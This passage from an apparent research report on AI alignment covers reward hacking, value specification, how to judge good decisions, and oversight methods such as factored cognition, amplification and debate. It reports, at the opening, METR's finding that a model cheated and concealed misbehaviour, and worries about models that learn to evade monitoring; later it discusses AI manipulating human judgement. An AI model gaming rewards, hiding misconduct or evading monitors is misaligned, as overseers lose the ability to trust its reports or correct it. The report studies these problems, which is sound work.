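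METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so open, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported similar incidents. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

None of these cases is a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective. But they argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, and they prove this under certain conditions. Under the same conditions, a system that acts at random is safe, and one with the right limits on its capability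 does valuable work. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also proves that catastrophic proxies are possible for a wide class of alignment tests, but concedes that, on an optimistic reading, this doesn't make them likely.

The premise that harm grows therefore seems right when a fixed proxy overrates rare answers or omits something that can get much worse. Ratings of advice probably have both faults. The amount of harm depends on how hard the system optimises the proxy and how soon someone corrects it.

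### Do language models already know what people value?

One objection to all this is that language models now understand human values well enough to supply the missing objective. Matthew Barnett argued a version of this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), responding to writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had imagined a person who wishes for their mother to get further away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. He used the example to argue that human values are too complex to fit into a simple wish.

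Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 doesn't behave like the genie. It generally does what people mean, and when they ask it whether an outcome is good or bad, it answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Because anyone can read its answers, a developer could soon ask such a model about any outcome and use its replies as an adequate "human value function". Barnett claimed that MIRI had thought it would be hard to write down a function that matches human judgement, and that this now looks easier. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

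According to Barnett, MIRI replies that the hard part was always making a system care. He quotes Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, as saying that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful system at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. Barnett answers by citing Soares's 2017 talk about the enchanted broom that floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. In that talk, Soares said the first difficulty was everything that Mickey's objective had left out. Much of the exchange is about who believed what, though Barnett himself thinks that matters far less than the current arguments.

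Barnett's evidence is strong on the problem of writing goals down, but much weaker on the problem of getting a system to pursue them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. The concealment suggests that the model presumably had some grasp that people would object, but this was not enough to stop it. A year after his post, Barnett restated his point as the claim that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This can be true of everyday requests and still fail where a score rewards something other than what the user intended.

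Barnett considers the objection that a value function needs better than human-level moral judgement to avoid disaster. He calls this standard unreasonable and thinks it is inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay, which required only the judgements that the person making the wish would make. That seems a fair reading of the essay. But if a developer uses a model's verdicts as a reward, the verdicts are a proxy. Sensible answers to ordinary questions are poor evidence about the strange cases that a long search finds, just as the reward in the three-answer example looked fine until the system had drafted enough answers. An ordinary person's judgement may be good enough for a system that searches only a little.

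### Doing what people intend

Even if developers solved both of these problems, so that a system understood exactly what its user intended and did it, the patient would still have to decide whether to want the operation. A government with such a system could carry out its policy on nuclear weapons more effectively, even if it was mistaken about what the policy was for. Barnett's proposal deliberately leaves this open. He counts a value function as adequate if it is about as good as humans are, but the patient went to an adviser because their present judgement didn't seem good enough to them. They want their *considered judgement*, i.e. what they would conclude after thinking long and well with the relevant facts.

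Someone whose main fear is extinction can reasonably say that choosing what AI should aim at can wait. Barnett quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he wants only an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not perfect goals or answers to moral dilemmas on which sensible people disagree. If Soares is right about where most of the difficulty lies, choosing the aim is also the smaller part of the work. But it may still matter a great deal, because once systems reliably do what people intend, the results will depend on which goals people give them.

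People have always acted on aims they had not thought through, and have often noticed the mistake and changed course. Whether they can keep doing so depends on a condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that the system must not change the world faster than people can react. One could therefore test the claim that power outgrows direction by comparing how fast optimisers change things with how fast people revise what they ask for. If people can keep up, tools for deliberation would mainly help them live better, and would matter less as protection against disaster. If they can't, they need either to deliberate faster and better or to slow the optimisers down.

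## What counts as deciding well

Nobody can tell whether people are deliberating better without some idea of what better deliberation is. The fifth premise, that people would choose better with AI's help, depends on such a standard, and so does any attempt to train an adviser to make that premise true.

Take Ines, a 35-year-old accountant who can either become a partner in her firm or retrain as a maths teacher. She talks it over with an AI adviser and chooses teaching. There are at least four ways to judge whether she decided well.

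### Four standards

The obvious test of a decision is how things turn out, but that test is hard to apply. Ines decided well by this test if her life goes better as a teacher than it would have gone as a partner, and nobody will ever see the life she turned down. Researchers can partly get around this by giving an adviser to some people at random and comparing them with the rest, but they then have to choose what to compare, such as income or reported happiness. How much each of those matters is part of what Ines was trying to decide. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. If her school closes in the second year, that doesn't show that she chose badly.

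We could instead judge Ines's decision by how she made it. Perhaps she found out what teachers earn, spent a week in a classroom, and noticed that the partnership appealed to her mainly because the offer was flattering. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people who plan as carefully as their information allows have no reason to reproach themselves if the plan fails. This standard is convenient for training because a grader can check the procedure by reading the transcript. But an adviser can easily game it by raising every consideration on a list without helping Ines weigh any of them.

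Another option is to ask Ines in ten years whether she is glad of her choice. This leaves the verdict to her, but people often come to love the lives they choose. If she would be glad either way, her answer won't show which choice was better. An adviser that optimised for endorsement might even steer her toward whichever career would change her tastes the most. Her later view is more informative if she would be glad to have chosen teaching and would regret choosing the partnership.

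The last standard is whether a decision agrees with the considered judgement Ines would reach if she thought long and well enough. By this standard, bad luck doesn't count against a decision, and neither flattery nor later changes in her tastes count in its favour. It depends partly on the other standards, since many of the facts she would need are about outcomes, and "thinking well" requires some account of a sound procedure. But Ines will never do all of this thinking, so nobody can observe what she would have concluded. Considered judgement is still the best target of the four, and the others are more useful as evidence about it.

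### Reflective equilibrium and ideal advisers

Rawls also gave the best-known account of how such thinking might work. Suppose Ines believes that people should do whatever work helps others most, but also feels sure that her brother was right to give up medicine for painting. She can't keep both views, so she qualifies the principle or changes her mind about her brother, and then tries the result on other cases. When her principles and her judgements about cases fit together, she has reached what Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. (Rawls used "considered judgements" for the confident, level-headed judgements that people start from, but this report uses the term for the conclusion.) The method depends on decent starting points, because prejudices can also be consistent with one another.

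Other philosophers have used an imaginary adviser to define what is good for a person. In papers from 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make his dehydration worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

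Michael Smith made a similar proposal about reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and later stressed that the ideal self should be treated as an adviser, not an example. An Ines with perfect patience might love teaching fourteen-year-olds, but she could still advise the real Ines, who has a temper, to stay in accounting. Smith also thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

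David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be as well informed as these theories require. To know what each career is like, the ideal Ines would need to have lived both. But part of being a contented partner may be never having wanted anything else, which someone who vividly remembers twenty years in a classroom can't experience. She could forget one life before living the other and then recover both sets of memories, but it isn't clear that she would compare them well. Sobel also suggested that a vastly improved self might see the real person's life as hardly worth living. A year later, Connie Rosati argued that someone who had absorbed all that information might have changed so much that her preferences would have no more authority for the real person than a wise stranger's.

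These objections are serious if considered judgement is meant to define what is good for someone. They matter less if it is used as a guide for building tools, because a tool that gives Ines the equivalent of a month's careful thought instead of an evening's leaves her recognisably herself. They matter more the further the imagined thinker is from the real person.

### The same idea for everyone

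Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person's career to what people should have a superintelligence do. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without really helping him. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what people would agree they wanted "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

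Yudkowsky describes three ways such an extrapolation can become unreliable, and all of them could apply to Ines. The extrapolation has a lot of *spread* if small accidents would determine which career a better-informed Ines preferred. It contains *muddle* if she would want the other career whichever one she took. There is a lot of *distance* between her and the person giving the advice if she would need years of education before it made sense to her. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI is supposed to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

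Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other like this. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. A present-day AI adviser seems closer to a friend giving advice than to a superintelligence, since it can explain its reasons and Ines can reject them.

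It is also unclear how far knowing more would lead people to agree on moral questions. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports a survey of roughly 1,000 US workers. Many said their moral views wouldn't change even if they changed their minds about seemingly relevant facts, such as whether a fetus is conscious in the case of abortion. They may be wrong about how they would react. But respondents generally liked the idea of society using some process of reflection to decide policy, so people may find it easier to agree on how to think a question through than on the answer.

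### Predicting slow judgements

A machine might be able to predict considered judgements that nobody can observe. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* proposed an agent that takes the action people would approve of most after slow judgement, which could involve long reasoning, experiments and discussion with experts. The obstacle is the time needed to collect training data. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimates that one slow judgement could take five hours, so even a thousand training examples would require 5,000 hours of work.

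Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to reduce the need for slow judgements by combining a few of them with many quick ones. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements on two tasks, which were estimation (such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg) and judging whether statements by politicians and journalists were true. For the estimates, each person gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. For the political statements, the periods were 30 seconds, 90 seconds and six minutes, and people could search the web.

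The algorithms had to predict each person's final probability, whether or not it was accurate. The researchers scored them by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's final one.

| Method | Error on estimates | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all slow judgements in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
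| Best algorithm, with about 97% of those slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict full confidence in the correct answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Quick judgements seem to have replaced most of the slow ones with little loss. This is weak evidence, because people's slow judgements differed less from their quick ones than the researchers had hoped. The algorithm that did best with the full data used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person. It worked from other people's answers to the same question, so it could not make predictions for a question that nobody had answered. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test of the idea, and Ought reported that non-trivial predictions had been hard to make.

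Present-day language models could probably answer many more of the questions correctly. But the last row of the table shows that knowing the truth is different from knowing what someone will conclude, at least after a few minutes' thought. Even an algorithm that was given the correct answers, and predicted people's average response to true or false statements accordingly, had an error of about 0.11 on both tasks, worse than the best algorithm's on the estimates. Similarly, an adviser could know everything about teaching and still be wrong about what Ines would decide. Evans and colleagues tried a task closer to hers, asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but got too few responses.

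### A target that moves

Considered judgement is hard to predict, and it also changes. In a 2018 talk published by Ought, Stuhlmüller said that the aim of training was to choose steps of thinking "that people would endorse after deliberation". He then pointed out a "weird loop", in which the system is meant to improve deliberation, but improved deliberation is also part of the standard for training it. Even recording people's reasoning so that a machine can learn from it changes how they reason.

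Stuhlmüller saw an opportunity in this. The people judging the system could use it to judge better as it improves, which would keep the standard a step ahead. He compared this to self-play, in which a program improves at a game such as Go by competing against itself. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because no rules determine whether Ines should teach the way the rules of Go determine who has won, however strong the players become.

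Suppose Ines gives income a weight w, from 0 to 1, and each conversation with the adviser moves w halfway toward 0.4. If she starts at 0.9, w goes to 0.65, 0.53 and 0.46, and if she starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.36. She ends up near 0.4 wherever she began. If each conversation instead doubles the distance between w and 0.5, then after five conversations a start at 0.51 has become 0.82 and a start at 0.49 has become 0.18. Stuhlmüller asked whether a real system would be chaotic or whether all careful ways of setting it up would converge, and he left the question open.

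Convergence wouldn't be enough anyway, since an adviser could talk everyone round to 0.4 just because its developers liked that number. The loop is vicious if Ines approves of her new view only because the adviser taught her to. It needn't be vicious, since education also changes the judgement people later use to assess their education. The test is whether anything outside the loop can count against the adviser. Its forecasts about teachers' pay and working hours may turn out to be wrong. An adviser that someone else built differently may disagree. Or Ines might have rejected the change if someone had told her at the start how her mind was going to change. These checks work best on facts and worst on the weights, where Ines most needs help.

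### Reflection may end in different places

Even without a biased adviser, the order in which Ines considers things could determine what she concludes. If she spends a week in a lively classroom and then reads about burnout among teachers, she may see burnout as a risk worth managing. If she reads about burnout first, she may see tired faces everywhere in the same classroom. In either case she has the same facts and has thought carefully, so "her considered judgement" might not refer to any one conclusion. Rawls left open whether reflective equilibrium is unique, and Smith only hoped that fully rational people would converge.

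The best reply is to treat disagreement between the routes as information. An adviser could take Ines through the reasons in more than one order, or ask her to argue from the opposite starting point, and tell her if the answer changes. If most routes lead to teaching, she has learned something. If they divide evenly, an adviser that followed Yudkowsky's rule about spread would not guess, and might suggest a step that keeps both careers open, such as teaching an evening class. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Ines can't undo having seen the classroom, and there are far more orders than anyone could try.

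### Human reasoning may break down

A more troubling worry comes from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, who sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the kinds of faults found in image-recognition systems. These systems can fail badly on pictures unlike those in their training data, and on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. People's moral instincts developed in a narrow range of situations, so they may give more or less random answers if, say, a computer game accidentally produces creatures that seem conscious and someone has to decide whether to switch the game off.

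This could go wrong even with an AI that sincerely tries to help. If it searches for the argument Ines would find most convincing, it may find one that is wrong but that she can't resist. An AI that tried to change her values for its own purposes would be worse. Dai points out that success at manipulation is easy to measure, because the manipulator only has to check whether the target now accepts the idea. Defence is harder, because it requires telling manipulation apart from useful information. In Ought's terms, manipulating people is a closed task and protecting their judgement is an open-ended one, so machine learning should get better at manipulation first.

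One reply is that people judge by both gut feeling and explicit reasoning, and can use each to check the other. If a grand theory implies that a whole class of people must die, most people instinctively distrust it. Explicit reasoning has also worked fairly well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepts that this is a safety mechanism, but notes that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they already want to believe. He doubts that the mechanism would survive a determined search for its weak points.

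Dai's worry counts against any adviser that searches hard for persuasive arguments, including one whose developers defined success as Ines's agreement after reflection. It is a reason for slower changes, and for advisers whose reward doesn't depend on which conclusion Ines reaches. It doesn't show that people should deliberate without help, because other people's AI systems may try to influence them anyway.

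### Choices with no best answer

So far we have assumed that enough good thinking would favour one career. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options are *on a par*, meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains her argument using desserts, and it can also be applied to Ines's choice of career.

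1. The partnership is neither better nor worse than teaching.
2. The partnership with an extra £500 a year is better than the partnership without it.
3. The partnership with the extra £500 is still not better than teaching.
4. If the partnership and teaching were equally good, the extra £500 would have made the partnership better than teaching. So they are not equally good.

Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so no scoring of the careers can fit all of these judgements. Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve such choices and shouldn't try. Chang thinks that when the reasons don't settle a choice, people can still choose rationally by committing themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it.

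A sceptic would say that one career is better and Ines just doesn't know which. Chang answers that someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet knows all there is to know about which they find tastier, and can still find the choice hard. That answer is less convincing for careers, because Ines can't try twenty years of each. But *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) reports that most philosophers in the field think some such choices would stay hard even with perfect information.

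A developer might avoid a single score by having the adviser list every option that no other option beats in all respects. Wang objects that the list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because only the second includes cake, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The list also can't distinguish options that are equally good from options on a par. Wang thinks an ensemble might help but explores the idea only conceptually, and he criticises Goodman and Chang for not saying which kinds of AI they mean. He treats language models separately, since they can take several objectives into account and label a choice as hard.

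Language models suggest a limit to Goodman's argument. Developers train an adviser by scoring its answers, not the careers it compares, so the highest-scoring answer could be that the two careers are on a par, followed by an account of what each would commit Ines to. An adviser that always reported something like 71 for teaching and 69 for the partnership would mislead her into thinking that the numbers were enough to decide between them. But if Ines rates answers as the eye-surgery patient does, she may prefer the numbers, and training on her ratings would then produce an adviser that gives them.

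## How a hard question can be broken into parts a person can check

Ines and the eye-surgery patient would train a bad adviser if they could only rate how good its answers look. Ought wanted to give people a better basis for their ratings by breaking a question they can't judge into smaller questions they can.

### The delegation problem

The eye-surgery patient can't check the outcome, which comes too late, or the adviser's full reasoning. Stuhlmüller points out that people already have this problem with human experts. Someone who funds cancer research wants the best treatment, while the researchers also want papers and citations, and the funder can't easily tell which of these aims a project serves.

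The patient can still answer some small questions, such as which of two lists better matches the contents of ten Reddit posts. Ought proposed using many judgements like this to reward good answers to the large question.

### Many small workspaces

*Factored cognition* means solving a large question through many small tasks, each done with little knowledge of the whole. In the design that Ought presented in 2018, it works like this:

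1. A person opens a workspace, which contains a question and a budget.
2. They can write notes on a scratchpad, reply to the question, or ask sub-questions and divide the budget among them.
3. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different person, who has the same options.
4. The answers return to the person who asked, who uses them to reply or to ask something else.

Each person sees only their own workspace, which holds their question, anything that came with it and the answers to their own sub-questions, and they have perhaps 15 minutes to work. These limits are a handicap, but they put everything that shaped the answer on record. A doctor who has thought about a case for weeks may have impressions that she couldn't write down, so a machine couldn't learn from them. Such impressions have no time to build up when tasks are short and isolated.

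A short question can't hold much information. Someone asked why a character in a novel crashed a car needs the novel to answer. People therefore pass each other pointers, which are references to longer texts that the recipient can open. One person can forward a patient's medical file without reading it, and another can send back a long report.

The tree of workspaces grows quickly. If each person asks two sub-questions, a tree with ten levels below the original question has 2,047 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, they take about 512 hours. People can also use some of this time to choose a method, by first asking "What approach should we take to this question?" and then having someone carry out the approach. Ought considered this essential for very hard problems, because otherwise the tree can be no better than the first person's idea of how to divide the question.

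Workspaces can carry out any algorithm, so if factored cognition fails on a problem, it is because people couldn't build the right procedure out of short tasks. Finding that procedure may be most of the difficulty. Ought's example of a hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who has reached that page has learned concepts by solving many easier problems, which nobody can do in 15 minutes. Understanding what a patient cares about may be similar, if it depends on having known them for years.

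### Amplification and imitation

Few patients could pay for 512 hours of other people's thinking. *Amplification* means making a question-answerer stronger by letting it put sub-questions to copies of itself. The workspaces do this with people, which is slow. Christiano's proposal, which Ought adopted, was to alternate amplification with *distillation*, i.e. training a fast model to imitate the slow group. Suppose developers start with a model M that is about as good as one person with 15 minutes and no helpers. The loop is then:

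1. Give a person a question Q.
2. The person splits Q into sub-questions.
3. Copies of M answer the sub-questions.
4. The person combines their answers into an answer A.
5. After doing this for many questions, train a new model to give A directly when it receives Q.
6. Replace M with the new model and go back to step 1.

After one round, the new model answers in one step a question that previously took a person and several helpers. In the next round, each helper is as good as that whole group. If each question were split into two sub-questions and nothing were lost in training, the model would match the tree of 2,047 workspaces after ten rounds, without anyone having to fill them.

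Ought warned that even a fairly low rate of inappropriate steps could add up when a model trained by imitation takes many steps in sequence, and it expected some subjects to be impossible to imitate efficiently. It later said that developers would probably need to use reinforcement learning instead of imitation to make the system competitive. Ought also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in its examples, which split up fairly ordinary problems. To go far beyond what a person could manage alone, people would have to specify general ways of learning and reasoning, which seems harder to get right.

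### Why supervise the reasoning

Ought distinguishes outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole on final results, from process-based systems, in which people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each one. Ines would have to wait to see how teaching turned out before rewarding an outcome-based adviser, or else reward it for an answer she liked. She could reward a process-based adviser for finding the right figures on teachers' pay and comparing them correctly with a partner's income.

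The simplest reason to supervise the process is that people can do it when no outcome is available in time, as with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. Ought also thought process supervision would leave a system less room to game a measure of outcomes. In the 2018 talk, it argued that any bad result would have to come through a series of steps that people had endorsed, though it called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour. Developers find it hard to switch approaches once they have built their systems around one, and Ought expected switching away from outcome-based systems to be much harder. It didn't know which approach the most powerful systems would use, so it wanted to promote process supervision early.

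This is a good argument for questions like Ines's, where the outcome is hardly available, but a less convincing reason to expect that developers in general will supervise the process. As Ought acknowledged, much of the appeal of AI is that nobody has to specify how to solve the problem. Training with verifiable rewards, which checks final answers, has since done very well.

Distillation also partly undoes the benefit, because the new model imitates the group's answers and people can't see whether it reached its answers by the steps they approved. Ought hoped that research on the inner workings of models would let people check this. A person's approval of a step is also only a proxy for the step being right, since a step can look right and be wrong, and Ought's argument doesn't remove this problem.

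### The eye-surgery question as a tree

*Factored evaluation* applies the same idea to judging answers instead of producing them. A model, or a pair of experts, gives two rival answers to a question, and a judge chooses between them. If the judge can't choose directly, they ask sub-questions, which also get rival answers, and so on until someone can decide by looking. The six questions below come from Ought, as do the rival answers about the operation, the factors and the posts. The other answers are illustrations.

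| Level | Question | Rival answers | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should I have the surgery or keep my glasses? | No, the risks outweigh the benefits / Yes, it pays for itself within ten years | Uses the winning answers at level 2 |
| 2 | Which factors should I consider? | Appearance, effectiveness / Fraud, mutations | Uses the winning answers at level 3 |
| 2 | How do the options compare on those factors? | Surgery saves money but may cause dry eyes / Surgery is better in every way | Asks about one factor at a time |
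| 2 | Given those comparisons, what should I decide? | No, because you mind dry eyes more than the expense / Yes, because the savings are large | Consults what the patient has said they care about |
| 3 | Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | Appearance, cost, complications / Fraud, cancer | Reads the posts |
| 3 | Which factors does the latest clinical trial mention? | Effectiveness, complications / Cost, fraud | Reads the trial |

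At every level, a judge sets the model's reward by choosing an answer. At level 3, a judge reads the posts, finds that they discuss appearance, cost and complications, and gives the model a reward of 1 for that list and 0 for the other. After many such choices, the model should answer these questions reliably. The judge at level 2 can then use the winning lists to reject "fraud, mutations", so that the model is rewarded for naming sensible factors. The winning answers at level 2 then let the judge at level 1 reward a good "yes" or "no" without being an expert on eyes. Ought describes this as effectively the same as amplification with reinforcement learning in place of imitation.

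But the judge at level 3 rewards an accurate account of ten posts, which can differ from an accurate account of what matters, since people who were unhappy with their surgery may write more posts. A person also has to judge whether posts and a trial are a sound basis for the list, because checking a text can't settle that.

The question of what to decide, given the comparisons, could be split further, but at some point the answer depends on how heavily this patient weighs dry eyes against money. The tree separates that open-ended judgment from the facts and leaves it to the patient, who can then concentrate on the part nobody else can do for them.

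Nobody could mark such a judgement right or wrong, so Ought began its experiments with factual questions about articles that the judges had not read. One article described Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. Two experts answered the judges' questions, one as honestly as they could and the other trying to fool them. Each judge saw only one question. The first question was whether the ship could have worked. The next asked for the best argument that it could, which was that a television programme had built a boat from the same material. Further questions narrowed the issue to whether the boat's builders thought a full-size ship would work, and a quotation from the article showed that they doubted it.

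### How errors build up

Each step in a tree can go wrong. Suppose that every step is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the conclusion depends on every step being right. A question with four sub-questions takes five steps, and all five are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If each sub-question has four sub-questions, there are 21 steps, and all of them are right only 34% of the time. For all 21 steps to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

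Real trees may do better, because not every mistake changes the conclusion. The judge may reject "fraud, mutations" even if one of the level 3 lists is slightly wrong.

Another remedy is to have several people judge each step. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

So the majority is right 94% of the time. If three judges, each right 95% of the time, vote on each of the 21 steps, a step is right 99.3% of the time and the whole tree 86% of the time. This takes three times the work of using one judge per step, which would get the whole tree right only 34% of the time.

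However, the benefit of adding judges depends mostly on their errors being independent. Suppose that every judge gets the same one question in ten wrong, perhaps because the wrong answer fits a common belief, and that on all other questions the judges are independent and right eight times out of nine. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 89% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 90%. If the judges share all their errors, five are no better than one. Copies of the same model probably share many of their errors, so adding copies may help much less than adding people. The share of questions that every judge gets wrong may also grow in training, because a model optimised for the judges' choices is rewarded for finding answers that fool them all.

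### Debate as one path through the tree

Filling in a whole tree takes a lot of work, and a small part of it may be enough to show which answer is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person judges between them. The systems state their answers, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge picks a winner, and the verdicts serve as rewards in training, where one system's gain is the other's loss. After training, a system can answer the question without a debate.

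"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Neither of them goes through beaches, prices or the weather in February. The possible points and replies form a tree, and the debate follows one path through it. If both sides are strong and each picks its best point, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur Go player can watch two professionals play and conclude that the winner is probably better, without understanding the moves.

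Debate can also be shallower than amplification. An amplification tree that compares destinations in pairs needs about ten levels to find the best of 1,000. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if one exists, so a judge who can compare any two places needs only two statements.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every new statement consistent with whatever the judge can check, while the opponent wins by exposing a single flaw. Neither side has to lie, because both can give the same answer.

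Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting, and they list several ways debate could fail. Judges may stick to false beliefs they already hold. A majority vote among judges might help, but only with errors they don't share. Many decisions also require weighing several lines of evidence together, and a debate follows only one. The two sides might agree that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, as Chang would say of Ines's two careers. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be answered with confidence, although debate would be useless if this argument always won.

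The mathematical case for debate is stronger, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice says there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are really 172. Bob asks her how many there are in each half of the range. At least one of her counts must be wrong, and Bob has to know which one so that he can ask the same question about that half. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. This kind of debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

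### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes Bob can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere. But he can't tell where, because finding the factors of such a number can be so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on the difficulty. If one claim in ten is false in each round and he has to guess which, his chance of following the flaw through three rounds is one in 1,000.

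An argument like this, whose flaw neither side can locate, is called an *obfuscated argument*. This one looks suspicious, but a long case for an operation might not, because honest arguments can be long too. Either way, the judge would hear one side say every step is sound and the other say there must be a mistake somewhere. Amplification has the same weakness, since a question may split into parts the model can't answer.

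One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates of this kind in which an honest side with realistic computing power can always succeed, even against a liar with exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own working is short.

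*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path through the tree but makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each claim is and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the parts of that claim until they reach a claim a person can judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong. Before the last round, his error is measured as the gap between the probability he gave a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts.

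Suppose that one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, and Bob's probability for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, Bob can give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, and that he needs computing power comparable to hers.

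Bob can use the same response against a good argument. If a conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, a small doubt about each may be enough to cast serious doubt on the conclusion. Honest arguments therefore have to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten claims, ρ is 10, because one wrong claim is enough to make it fail and a different claim could be wrong each time. If it needs only six of the ten to be true, ρ is 2, because five have to be wrong at once. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that means about 8 debates when ρ is 2 and about 1,000 when ρ is 10, ignoring constant factors.

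When an argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat it if it is false, but Alice may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many vague claims. That seems reasonable for advice about surgery. It would be a bad rule for mathematical proofs, which they suggest checking with software instead.

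Their guarantee also holds only on average, not for every question, and it assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-question she raises. The bound on Bob's extra work grows so fast with the number of claims per round that ten claims would multiply the bound by about a billion, so the result mainly applies to arguments with only a few claims per round. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem. Since the last round depends on a person's judgement, the protocol doesn't correct errors that people share.

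Even a debate that rewards honesty would be only part of a case for trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a case for an AI that does research inside an AI company. For the case to hold, the AI must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also not become much less honest once it is in use, which Buhl and colleagues propose to ensure by continuing to train it. Finally, the setting must tolerate some errors. A company can often repeat a doubtful experiment, but a patient who acts on bad advice about surgery may not be able to undo the result.

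## What experiments on breaking up and debating questions have found

Ought began testing in 2018 whether people could solve hard problems through many short, isolated tasks. Researchers have since tried using language models to split questions, and have tested debate with both people and models as judges. Nearly all of this work uses questions with known answers, because researchers could not have scored the results otherwise.

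### Programming in ten-minute turns

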